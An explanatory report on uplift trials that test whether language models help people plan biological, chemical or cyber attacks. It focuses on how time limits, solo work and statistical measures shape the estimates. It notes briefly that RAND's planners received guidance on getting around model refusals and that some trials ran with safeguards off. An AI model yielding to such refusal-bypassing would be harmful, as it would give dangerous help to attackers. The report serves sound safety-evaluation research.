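# How time limits and solo work in AI uplift trials affect estimates of what determined teams could gain

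## What uplift trials measure and the limits they set

An uplift trial compares people who have access to an AI model with people who don't, as both attempt the same task. Uplift is how much better people do with the AI than without it. Researchers have run similar experiments on education, programming and political persuasion. This report covers trials of dangerous capabilities, which test whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, would help somebody plan a biological attack, carry out difficult laboratory work or break into a computer network. Because researchers can't let volunteers attempt the real thing, participants instead write a plan, carry out a harmless procedure that requires similar skills, or attack a practice network.

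### How a trial produces a number

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a laboratory trial with the usual design of an uplift trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to work with AI models and 76 to work without them. The assignment was random because people who chose AI for themselves might be keener or better prepared, and the comparison would then mix those differences with the effect of the model.

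The 76 people in the control arm had search engines, online textbooks, scientific databases and video sites, but the researchers blocked AI tools on their laptops and the network. Trials usually use ordinary internet access as the baseline because a novice with a search engine can already learn a good deal, and researchers want to know what the model adds. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they had no email or chat, so nobody could ask a knowledgeable friend. The staff who judged the samples did not know which arm each one came from.

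A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures. Hong and colleagues recorded whether each person completed three core laboratory tasks. Trials of planning use grades instead. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, a US policy research organisation, had eight experts score attack plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, so a plan with a 9 and a 1 gets a 3 rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give.

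Suppose a trial has 100 people in each arm, and 10 finish the task without AI and 15 with it. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, here 15% divided by 10%, or 1.5. The risk difference is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it, here 5 percentage points. ("Risk" here means the chance of success; the term comes from medical statistics, where the endpoint is often an illness.) On an easier task, where 40 people succeed without AI and 60 with it, the ratio is again 1.5 but the difference is 20 points. The difference is needed to estimate how many extra successes to expect in a given number of attempts.

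Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio as the standard measure and apply it to grades and speeds as well as success rates. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value, which they would treat as a flag for a new capability. Ratios of grades need care, because a plan that scores 50% higher on a rubric is not necessarily 50% more likely to work. Some papers report an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in the two arms. It exaggerates the risk ratio when success is common. In the example, the odds ratio is 1.6 for the hard task and 2.25 for the easy one.

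### The decisions that rest on the result

AI developers run these trials mostly to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. In the public commitments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues, OpenAI promises to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic promises to track whether its models "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the person could have done without the model, which is why a trial needs a control arm. Anthropic's own trials contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial by the AI data company Scale AI and the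 biosecurity group SecureBio.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) defined material uplift in advance. On at least one measure, the gain had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the scale. It also had to appear both when people planned with the AI from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. Of the four weapon types, only radiological met these criteria. Amazon added targeted training data and updated its content filters before wider release, and the results of a repeat test were below the thresholds. Because the rule uses absolute differences, it can exclude large relative gains. If AI raised experts' estimate of a plan's chance of success from 2% to 8%, the estimate would quadruple but the gain would still be below the ten-point threshold.

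Governments want results from uplift trials to judge which threats are growing and what to require of companies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of the most advanced systems to test whether their models could help produce biological or nuclear weapons and to report the findings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, commissioned RAND to run a trial on cyberattacks because there was little evidence about attackers below expert level. The trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), therefore tested people at several skill levels.

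### Typical users and determined groups

A risk ratio from any of these trials is an average over the participants, under the conditions in which they worked. It can help estimate how much typical users gain from current models. Someone planning for a catastrophe usually needs an upper bound, which is a level that the true capability of a stated kind of actor, such as a persistent and organised group, is unlikely to exceed. Vaccaro and colleagues also distinguish "worst-case uplift for determined bad actors" from average improvements for typical users.

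Hong and colleagues give a "95% credible upper bound" of about 2.6 for the risk ratio on a typical task of the kind they studied. This bound reflects statistical uncertainty about the average effect on novices who worked alone for eight weeks with mid-2025 models. The term makes it easy to confuse with a limit on what determined teams could gain. A trial with ten times as many participants would narrow the range, but it would still measure the effect on novices working alone for eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

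Random assignment makes the two arms alike, but it does not make the participants resemble attackers. For three of the four weapon types, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in a relevant subject and excluded people who had completed a degree in the field. They reasoned that skilled people can already plan an attack, so a release decision should depend on the people whom the model newly enables. This is a fair way to study novices, but it leaves out groups that have one trained biologist and need help with everything else. Such a group might show a smaller risk ratio than a novice because it starts from a higher level, yet still get much further. An upper bound therefore has to describe what the group can achieve with AI, which the ratio alone does not show.

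In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) argued that RAND's planning trial and a 2024 trial by OpenAI were so limited that policymakers should treat them mainly as a basis for better studies. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still cites both trials to support the view that general-purpose models added little to what people could already do with the internet.

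### Conditions in the main trials

The table lists the conditions people worked under in the main published trials from 2024 to 2026. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, mainly trained refusals and separate filters. The rows for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are based on the surveys by Gupta and colleagues and Vaccaro and colleagues and, for Anthropic's planning trial, on a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices. The smallest laboratory trial with a full paper is a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* by Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025). A dash means that the summary used for a row omits the detail, and "Not disclosed" means that the trial's own full report omits it.

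| Trial | People | Alone or in teams | Time allowed | Planning or hands-on | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, biology, 2024: Mouton and colleagues | 45 | 15 teams of three | Seven weeks, at most 80 hours each | Planning | Apparently on |
| OpenAI, biology, 2024 | 100 | Alone | — | Planning | Mixed: GPT-4 and a research variant |
| Anthropic, several weapon types, 2024 | 30 | — | — | Written answers | Mixed: two versions of Claude 3 |
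| Meta, cyber, 2024 | 62 | — | — | Hands-on | — |
| Anthropic, biology planning, 2025 | 8–10 per arm | — | Up to two days | Planning | Off |
| Anthropic, biology laboratory, 2025 | 8 | — | — | Hands-on | — |
| Los Alamos, biology, 2025: Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Alone | About three days, with a second attempt | Hands-on | Not stated in the methods section |
| Active Site, biology, 2026: Hong and colleagues | 153 | Alone | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Hands-on | Filters off |
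| Scale AI and SecureBio, biology, 2026: Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Alone | 1.5 to 13 hours, depending on the task | Computer-based problems | On |
| RAND, cyber, 2026: Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | — | — | Hands-on | On |
| Amazon, four weapon types, 2026: Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Alone | Six hours, plus four for one group | Planning | Not disclosed |

RAND's planning teams received guidance on getting around a model's refusals, which implies that the safeguards were on. The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's planning trial as using "groups of 8-10 participants", but Gupta and colleagues count 8 to 10 people per condition, so "groups" here means trial arms rather than teams. The total listed for Amazon is the one the paper reports, although the paper's group sizes add up to 531. Vaccaro and colleagues mention two more Anthropic trials from 2025. One had 24 participants.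 The other was for Claude Opus 4.5, and they list its design and size as not provided.

Only RAND's planning trial is known to have used teams, and its members had about half the working hours of Active Site's solo novices. No trial in the table is known to have given a team hands-on work with the safeguards off. The most recent trial in the table is Amazon's, from July 2026. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reanalyzes Active Site's transcripts but adds no participants or working time.

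### Why trials stay short and solo

Cost is the most obvious reason trials limit time and test people alone. Thirty-nine four-hour laboratory sessions for each of Active Site's 153 participants come to almost 24,000 hours. At the $28 to $50 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid their participants, wages alone would cost $0.7 million to $1.2 million. Teams raise the cost of each observation because their members produce one result between them. RAND's 45 planners produced 15 plans, and Active Site would have needed 459 people to test 153 teams of three instead of 153 individuals. Recruiting and grading are also expensive. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and vetted over 2,000 registrants by hand to end up with 527, and experts then rated each plan four to six times.

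Safety concerns limit hands-on work in particular. Romero-Severson and colleagues list safety first among their criteria for choosing a task. They say novices should handle nothing hazardous, no likely mistake should create a hazard, and somebody should watch the novices throughout. These rules exclude most of what a real attacker would do. The rules also make a long project expensive to supervise, and a long, realistic project would teach participants more of the skills that worry the researchers.

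In Active Site's trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or attended fewer than 35 of the 39 sessions, and Hong and colleagues counted them as not having completed the tasks. Losing a participant removes one observation from a solo trial, but in a team trial it also changes the conditions for the remaining teammates. If members of three-person teams dropped out independently at Active Site's 16% rate, about 41% of the teams would lose at least one member before the end.

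Solo work also gives a cleaner comparison. Mouton and colleagues judged that differences in skill, background and approach between their teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. They had only one internet-only team for each of four scenarios, so a single good strategist could shift the result. Such differences tend to even out across 150 individuals. Keeping AI away from a control group is also easier when people work alone for a few hours than when teams work for months. Even with blocked devices and a ban on studying at home, 4 of Active Site's 76 control participants reported occasional use of AI tools.

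New models can also come out during a long trial. OpenAI and Anthropic each released one during Active Site's eight-week trial, and the researchers gave both to the AI arm partway through. RAND collected its cyber data between September 2025 and January 2026 and published in May. By June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools and little human direction, had already changed what novices could do. A trial that takes half a year is of little use to a developer planning to release a model in a few weeks.

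## How a deadline changes the measured effect

A trial measures what people had achieved by the day it ended. If Active Site had stopped its trial after four weeks or run it for sixteen, different numbers of people would have finished in each arm, and the gap between the arms would probably have changed too. Whether more time makes AI look more or less useful depends on how AI helps and on whether researchers report the effect as a ratio or a difference.

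### Success curves

A success curve, F(t), gives the share of people who have finished a task by day t, so it never falls. A trial with a single deadline measures one point on the curve for people with AI and one point on the curve for people without it. The risk ratio and the risk difference are both calculated from those two points, so both depend on when the deadline falls. Most methods for studying such curves come from medicine, where they are called survival analysis because the event studied is often death, but the same mathematics applies when the event is finishing a task.

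Three examples show how much the day can matter. All their numbers are invented illustrations, not trial results.

In the one-step case, AI doubles people's speed. Without AI, about 1% of those still working finish each day (a rate of 0.01 a day), so the average time is 100 days. With AI, the rate is 0.02 and the average is 50 days. The fraction of people who have finished by day t is F(t) = 1 − e^(−rt), where r is the rate.

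In the five-step case, people must complete five such steps in order. AI again doubles their rate on each step, from 0.05 to 0.10 a day, which cuts the average time per step from 20 days to 10. Davis used this structure in a thesis on problem solving. If a solution requires several stages and each takes a random time of this kind, the total times follow a gamma distribution.

In the ceiling case, most people would never finish, however long they worked. AI raises the share who can ever finish from 20% to 40%, but those who can finish do so at the same rate in both arms, 0.02 a day.

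| Case | Day | Finished without AI | Finished with AI | Risk ratio | Risk difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 10 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 1.9 | 9 |
| One step | 50 | 39.3% | 63.2% | 1.6 | 24 |
| One step | 200 | 86.5% | 98.2% | 1.1 | 12 |
| Five steps | 20 | 0.4% | 5.3% | 14 | 5 |
| Five steps | 40 | 5.3% | 37.1% | 7.0 | 32 |
| Five steps | 100 | 56.0% | 97.1% | 1.7 | 41 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 3.6% | 7.3% | 2.0 | 4 |
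| Ceiling | 50 | 12.6% | 25.3% | 2.0 | 13 |
| Ceiling | 200 | 19.6% | 39.3% | 2.0 | 20 |

The ratios and differences use unrounded success rates.

### When a short trial overstates or understates the gain

In the one-step case, the ratio starts near 2 and falls towards 1 because everyone finishes eventually. The difference grows to 25 points on day 69 and then shrinks. A ten-day trial would therefore overstate the ratio for a group that has 200 days and slightly understate the difference. Multiplying the control group's 200-day completion rate of 86.5% by the ten-day ratio of 1.9 would give an impossible rate of more than 160%.

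On every day of the one-step case, people with AI who are still working are twice as likely to finish that day as people without it. Statisticians call this ratio of rates a hazard ratio. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, warn that readers often mistake it for a risk ratio, and that the two differ more as a study gets longer or more people have the event. The hazard ratio can also change over time even when the treatment stays the same. In their invented cancer trial, a drug halves the event rate in half the patients and does nothing for the rest, and the overall ratio changes from year to year because the patients at higher risk leave the comparison sooner. In an uplift trial, the most able people finish first, so by week eight the people still working with AI are no longer similar to those still working without it. Dumas and Stensrud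 recommend reading effects off the curves at stated times instead of using a hazard ratio.

The distortion is largest in the five-step case. In the first days the ratio is close to 32 (2⁵), because a very early finish requires a quick result on all five steps. On day 20 the ratio is still 14, but the difference is only 5 percentage points. Someone who added those 5 points to the control arm's 56% on day 100 would predict 61% with AI, but the true figure is 97%. The difference peaks at about 55 points, again on day 69.

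In the ceiling case, the ratio of success rates with and without AI is the same at every deadline. The difference between those rates grows as more of the people who are able to finish have had time to, so a short trial understates the difference at longer deadlines.

A short trial can also understate the ratio. Suppose AI raises the ceiling from 20% to 40%, as before, but people with AI lose the first ten days to bad advice. On day 10, some of the control arm have finished and nobody with AI has. The ratio is 1.1 on day 20, 1.7 on day 50 and almost 2 by day 200. Bad advice does slow people down in practice: Romero-Severson and colleagues observed that false statements by the AI about laboratory equipment caused volunteers "substantial confusion". *Restricted mean survival time* (Royston and Parmar, 2013) gives a medical example of the same pattern, in which surgery causes early deaths but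 helps the survivors. Measuring at a single deadline can't rule out this pattern, because the effect at one time may differ from the effect before or after it, even in direction, as *Methods for non-proportional hazards in clinical trials* points out.

### People who have not finished yet

When a participant is still working at the deadline, researchers know only that they would finish later, if at all. Statisticians call such a finishing time censored. It is still useful data, because "more than 56 days" rules out every shorter time.

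The usual way to draw a curve from censored data is the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time somebody finishes, the method multiplies the share still unfinished by the proportion of people under observation who didn't finish at that moment. A person who leaves on day 12 counts as under observation only until then. This works if the people who leave would have done about as well as those who stay. On a hard task, they may be leaving because they are failing, in which case the method overestimates the share who would finish. Counting everyone who leaves as a failure, as Hong and colleagues did for their main result, avoids that error but treats a person who quit in week two the same as one who tried for eight weeks.

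Censored data also can't show whether the people who haven't finished ever will. In the ceiling case, 25% of people with AI have finished by day 50. If everybody could finish, at a rate of about 0.006 a day, the figure would also be 25%. By day 200, 39% would have finished in the ceiling case and 69% if everybody could finish. For somebody worried about a group with plenty of time, which explanation is right matters more than anything the trial measured up to day 50.

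In the standard model of this problem, the success curve is F(t) = p × G(t), where p is the share of people who can ever finish and G(t) is the curve for those people alone. If the study is long enough, the curve flattens and its height estimates p. Stopping early makes p look too small. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, suggest accepting a study as practically long enough when only a small share, such as 1%, of those who will ever have the event (here, finishing) have yet to have it. In the ceiling case, reaching 1% takes 230 days, although half of the people who will ever finish have done so by day 35.

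Regal and Larntz (1976), in *Weibull Methods for Testing Individual Group Performance Models*, reanalyzed solving times for three puzzles that people had attempted under a time limit. Of the people working alone, 75% solved a puzzle called Rope in time, and the fitted model estimated that this share would stay at 75% with more time. For Gold Dust, 44% solved it in time and the model estimated that 56% eventually would, so the limit had apparently cut off some people who would have solved it.

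The Gold Dust estimate is shaky, though, with a standard error of 10 points, and a second family of curves gave 52% instead of 56%. Estimates like these depend on a part of the curve that nobody observed, and *No cure for cure models* calls inferring the curve's final level from the end of the data "wishful thinking". Extrapolation can suggest that a deadline was too short, but it is a weak basis for an upper bound.

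### Floor effects and statistical power

A floor effect occurs when almost nobody in either arm succeeds, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI helped. This happened in Active Site's trial, where only 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the core tasks. Researchers measure the problem with statistical power, the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a stated size if the effect is real.

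Suppose a trial gives the five-step task to 75 people in each arm and stops on day 20. On average, 0.3 people finish without AI and 4 finish with it. In about three out of four such trials, nobody in the control arm finishes, so the risk ratio has no finite value. If nobody finishes without AI and four people finish with it, the P value is 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05. This is the probability of a gap at least this large in AI's favor if AI made no difference. The trial's power is about 30%, so about seven in ten such trials would show no significant difference, even though AI doubles everyone's speed at every step.

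If the same 150 people work for 40 days, the expected numbers of successes are 4 and 28, and the power is above 99%. Extending the deadline can therefore help a great deal when a floor effect comes from too little time. It helps much less when nearly everyone would fail however long they had. If 1% of people can ever do the task without AI and 2% with it, a trial with 75 people in each arm would produce very few successes even with no deadline.

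Stricter standards of proof make short trials even less likely to detect a real effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)* proposes a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims that AI caused an effect. This reduces false alarms, but it would cut the power of the 20-day trial from about 30% to about 3%. The paper also recommends reporting the size of the effect with a confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For a safety decision, this interval is more useful than knowing only whether the result was significant. With a result of 0 against 4, the interval would show that the data fit a very large ratio, which a reader could not learn from "no significant difference".

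### What partial progress adds

A person who completes four of the five steps and a person who never starts both count as failures under a pass-or-fail endpoint. Counting completed steps recovers much of the lost information. By day 20 of the five-step task, 26% of people without AI have completed at least two steps, compared with 59% of people with AI, or about 20 and 45 people in a trial with 75 in each arm. Counting people who have completed at least two steps, instead of only those who finish, would raise the trial's power from 30% to about 99%.

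Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend recording the number and type of mistakes in each part of a procedure, as well as whether people completed it in time. They want to learn how AI changes what people do, which a single pass-or-fail result can't show.

Medical statisticians have studied when grading progress works better than following people for longer. *Comparison of an ordinal endpoint to time-to-event, longitudinal, and binary endpoints* (Peterson, Vock and colleagues, 2019) used a planned trial of an influenza treatment to compare a six-level scale of patients' health on day 7, from death to a return to normal activities, with the time until patients left hospital. When at most 10% or at least 63% of untreated patients had left by day 7, a scale that spread patients evenly across its levels almost always had more statistical power. When between 20% and 50% had left, following patients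 for longer and recording when they left was nearly always better. These thresholds come from one assumed effect size, but the reasoning should carry over to uplift trials. When very few people succeed by the deadline, a little more time will add few successes, so grading how far people got is better. Extra days add many more successes when many people are close to finishing.

Step counts are good evidence that AI is helping but much weaker evidence of how many people will eventually finish, because help with early steps doesn't guarantee help with late ones. Suppose that AI doubles people's speed on the first two steps and does nothing for the other three. On day 20, 59% of people with AI would be past step two, against 26% without it, the same as if AI had doubled their speed on all five steps. But by day 100, 74% of people with AI would have finished, instead of the 97% who would have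 if AI had sped up every step. Without AI, 56% would have finished. If the last step also had a ceiling that AI didn't raise, the early lead could disappear.

### What finishing times add

Near the top of the curve, a pass-or-fail measure loses information in a different way. In the one-step task, the finishing times show that AI halved the average time. But by day 200 most people in both arms have finished, so the risk ratio is only 1.1, which suggests that AI hardly matters.

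Comparing average times only among people who finish understates the effect of AI. Those who finish the one-step task by day 50 take an average of 23 days without AI and 21 days with it, even though AI doubles the speed. The difference is small because the deadline excludes times over 50 days from both averages, and it excludes more of them from the control arm.

Royston and Parmar recommend the restricted mean, which includes everybody. It is the average time people spend on the task up to a chosen day, counting anyone who hasn't finished by then as having worked until that day. For the one-step task, the restricted mean up to day 200 is 86 days without AI and 49 days with it, a saving of 37 days. Up to day 10, the saving is less than half a day. So the restricted mean also depends on the deadline, and Royston and Parmar say researchers must state the day they chose.

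Recording scores throughout the work is better than recording only the final score because it shows whether participants were still improving when time ran out. Zhang and colleagues recorded scores at regular intervals.

### Which pattern points to which case

If stretching the AI arm's curve along the time axis makes it match the control arm's, AI is saving time, and a patient group could get the same result without it by working for longer. In the five-step case, people with AI reach 5.3% on day 20, and people without it reach 5.3% on day 40. In the one-step case, people with AI also reach any given percentage in half the time the control arm takes. In the ceiling case, no stretch makes the curves match, because the control arm never gets above 20%.

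The shape of the curves distinguishes the two cases in which AI saves time. If people start finishing right away and the rate gradually slows, one difficult step probably takes up most of the task. A long period with almost no successes, followed by a steep rise that begins earlier with AI, suggests several steps in sequence. Records of each step should then show that people with AI are further along before anybody finishes. The number of steps is harder to infer from times alone. Regal and Larntz warned that if a gamma distribution fits solving times well, this is most likely because it can take many shapes, not because the problem has several equally difficult stages.

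Two curves that flatten at different heights suggest that AI has raised the ceiling. The ratio between them should stay roughly constant over time, while the difference grows and then levels off. A short trial can't show this pattern. On day 10, the ratio is 1.9 in the one-step case and 2.0 in the ceiling case, too close for any trial of practical size to tell apart. Yet with enough time, the gain from AI disappears in the one-step case and remains at 20 points in the ceiling case.

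One recent trial in a field other than dangerous capabilities fits the time-saving pattern. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design? (2026)* found no significant difference in the average completion rate but about a 20% reduction in time with AI, a gain that measuring completion alone would have missed.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration (2026)* is harder to interpret. It tested a structured way of working with AI rather than access to AI, and saved snapshots of pairs' documents after 10, 20 and 30 minutes. Only 34% of pairs using the structured method reached a quality threshold, compared with 69% of the other pairs, but the pairs that reached it took almost the same time on average in both groups. This suggests that fewer pairs using the structured method could reach the threshold, however long they had. They could also have just been working more slowly, since a short deadline makes the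 average times of finishers look alike even when one group is much slower. Only a longer session could show which explanation is right.

AI probably has both effects on most real tasks, saving time on some steps and making others possible for people who would otherwise be stuck. Malaria researchers have a similar problem when they deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment, because the treatment may delay infection in everyone or prevent it completely in some people. *Statistical design and analysis of controlled human malaria infection trials* reports simulations in which the log-rank test, which compares the timing of events over the whole study, was the most powerful when the treatment only delayed infection. When some people were also fully protected, a test based on a model of both effects did better, but it became less reliable if the researchers had assumed the wrong shape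 for the model's curve.

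## What people working alone gained as trials ran longer

Researchers have published few real success curves to compare with these invented ones. Hong and colleagues recorded when each person finished over eight weeks, and Zhang and colleagues collected answers every half hour. Gupta and colleagues brought one group back for a second session, and Romero-Severson and colleagues let people who had failed try again. Most of the evidence on how extra hours affect the results of people working alone comes from these studies and some trials that Anthropic ran on its own models.

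### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The sessions in Active Site's eight-week trial totalled 156 hours, just under four full-time working weeks, and participants weren't allowed to study at home. A determined person would also read in the evenings and at weekends, so they would do far more work in eight weeks than the trial allowed.

Participants began with a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping a living sample healthy (upkeep), putting a product together from supplied parts (assembly) and making a harmless end product (production). A further task, measurement, tested whether people could analyze a sample. Participants could work on several tasks at once and make unlimited attempts, but the researchers opened the tasks on different dates. In the table, the time saved is the restricted mean for the arm without AI minus that for the arm with AI,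 so a negative number shows that people with AI took longer.

| Task | Days open | Finished without AI | Finished with AI | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Average days saved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 53 | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 3.3 |
| Upkeep | 53 | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 6.0 |
| Assembly | 44 | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | −0.4 |
| Production | 39 | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 1.4 |
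| Measurement | 23 | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.8 |
| All three core tasks | 53 | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | −0.1 |

The confidence interval for the main endpoint, finishing all three core tasks, is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Finishing times don't clarify the effect, because almost everybody was still working at the end. The restricted mean finishing time was about 52 days out of 53 in both arms.

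Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes. They chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, and specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% in a survey. Only 6.6% of the control arm finished, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would mean about 12% finishing with AI, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which would mean about 17%.

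The researchers later combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable each size of effect is given the results. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio is 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the model estimates a ratio of 1.32. This is higher than the observed ratio of 0.79 because the model also uses the results for single tasks, where people with AI usually did better.

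AI had its clearest effect on upkeep. Half the people with AI had finished by day 31, compared with day 45 for people without it. People with AI finished an average of six days sooner, which is statistically significant (P = 0.02), but the difference in how many people finished is just short of significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI finished, compared with 63% of those without it, a significant difference. But that comparison leaves out everybody who dropped out, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike.

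If AI only saved time on this task, the medians suggest that it cut the time needed by about 30%. The control arm would then have reached 69% around day 77, three and a half weeks after the trial ended. If AI also helped some people succeed who never would have without it, the control arm would have levelled off below 69%. The trial ended too early to show which is right. The medians are also imprecise, with confidence intervals of 21 to 42 days with AI and 35 days to beyond the end of the trial without it.

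Participants had to succeed at upkeep before they could attempt production, so slow progress on upkeep left them less time for production. Finishing upkeep on the median day left about 8 days for production in the control arm and about 22 in the AI arm. The AI arm's higher success rate at production, 18% against 12%, may therefore partly reflect an earlier start. A longer trial would have given the control arm a chance to catch up.

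When the trial ended, ten people with AI and four without it had made at least one acceptable product but had not finished assembly. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of them, the completion rate was higher among people with AI. The exception was the last step of assembly, which required two perfect products. Of the 22 people with AI who had made an acceptable product, 12 completed that step, compared with 14 of the 18 without AI.

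If all of them had finished in a few more weeks, the totals would have been 22 and 18, and AI's apparent disadvantage on assembly would have become a small advantage. The researchers argue that people who get further within the time limit may be more likely to finish eventually. But the ten people with AI could have been stuck. The models often gave wrong answers to the design questions in this task, and people with AI asked for supplies sooner but didn't ask for the right ones any sooner.

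Participants' opinions also changed between week 2 and week 8. People with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This would make sense if AI is more useful for getting started than for fixing what goes wrong later, although the people without AI were only guessing about its effect.

Hong and colleagues say estimating realistic success rates for novices may take larger pilot studies or "longer intervention periods to allow participants sufficient time for task completion". *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, attributes the low success rates to hard tasks, inexperienced participants and a "compressed timeframe". The researchers don't estimate how many more people would have finished with more time. The steps and finishing times suggest that some would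 have, but they don't show whether the gap between the arms would have grown.

### Up to 13 hours at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave people biology problems to solve on a computer, with time limits from 1.5 to 13 hours. Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and design exercises, usually one each.

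Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, a ratio of roughly 3.4. The researchers describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and Gupta and colleagues repeat that figure in their survey of earlier trials, but it is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

An odds ratio is convenient for combining tasks of different difficulty, but multiplying a group's chance of success by it exaggerates the gain. At 5% accuracy, there are 5 right answers for every 95 wrong ones, so the odds are 0.053. At 18%, the odds are 0.22, which is about 4.16 times as high, but accuracy is only 3.6 times as high. Starting from 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise accuracy to 81%, which is 1.6 times as high.

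Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best answer and their confidence in it. On most of the eight task sets, scores rose over time with AI and hardly changed without it. On these tasks, a shorter trial would have understated what AI added.

It is less clear that the gap would have kept growing. Four of the eight task sets had a 90-minute limit, which allows at most three half-hourly answers. Participants could also stop early if they felt they had made no real progress since their last answer. Scores without AI may therefore have stayed flat because people gave up, not because they could do no better. Overconfidence could also have led people in both arms to stop early, since somebody who is sure of a wrong answer has little reason to keep working. When people were completely sure of an answer, their average score was about 45% with AI and 35% without it.

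The exception was the longest exercise, a 13-hour virology problem. People with AI scored 0.53 on average and people without it 0.58, a difference that was not statistically significant, and scores with AI fell slightly over time. These results are weak evidence that the benefit of AI fades. The 13 hours consisted of two hours of reading, one part lasting up to an hour and five parts lasting up to two hours each, so nobody could spend more than two hours on any one part. Scores may also have fallen only because some later parts were harder.

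The comparison has other weaknesses. Only 15 people did the exercise, and all of them received the most important research paper on the subject. Zhang and colleagues think this removed the literature search, in which AI might have helped most. The instructions for the last part also left out a requirement that accounted for three of the ten grading criteria, so the researchers graded people on the other seven.

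The three five-hour coding exercises had mixed results. On one, the average score was 0.17 without AI and 0.78 with it. On another, everyone in both arms scored zero, so the exercise couldn't measure any difference AI made in five hours. Novices with AI often scored below the same models working alone, so the trial doesn't show the most that AI could have contributed in the time.

### A second session with AI

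In Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues gave everyone six hours to write an attack plan. One group of 175 people used AI from the start, and a second group of 178 planned without it. A third group, also of 178, planned without AI and later returned for four more hours to revise their plans with it.

Comparing the first plans shows what AI added in six hours. The revised plans are harder to interpret because no group revised without AI. The change between the two versions therefore combines the effect of AI with the effect of four more hours and a fresh look at the plan. Most people would probably improve a plan in four hours without help.

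Only radiological planning met the criteria for material uplift. For chemical plans, the scores for practical, non-scientific matters came close to the threshold after revision, but the extra time could account for some or all of that gain. For biological plans, where the researchers found the least uplift, AI and four more hours together seem to have made little difference. This is stronger evidence against a large effect than six hours with AI alone could provide, but only for people who spend ten hours on a plan.

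For at least one weapon type, AI significantly raised some scores at one stage of the work and significantly lowered some at the other. A project lasting months would consist largely of revising, testing and repairing earlier work, so a trial of first plans may be a poor guide to how much AI would help with such a project.

Gupta and colleagues tried to allow for the short sessions in grading the plans. They reminded the technical experts that participants had worked under time pressure, whereas a real adversary "might have weeks or months to prepare a plan". An expert could still give a high completeness score to a plan that covered all or most of the necessary steps in brief bullet points, if the expert was fairly sure the writer could have added detail. Leaving out a crucial step lowered the score.

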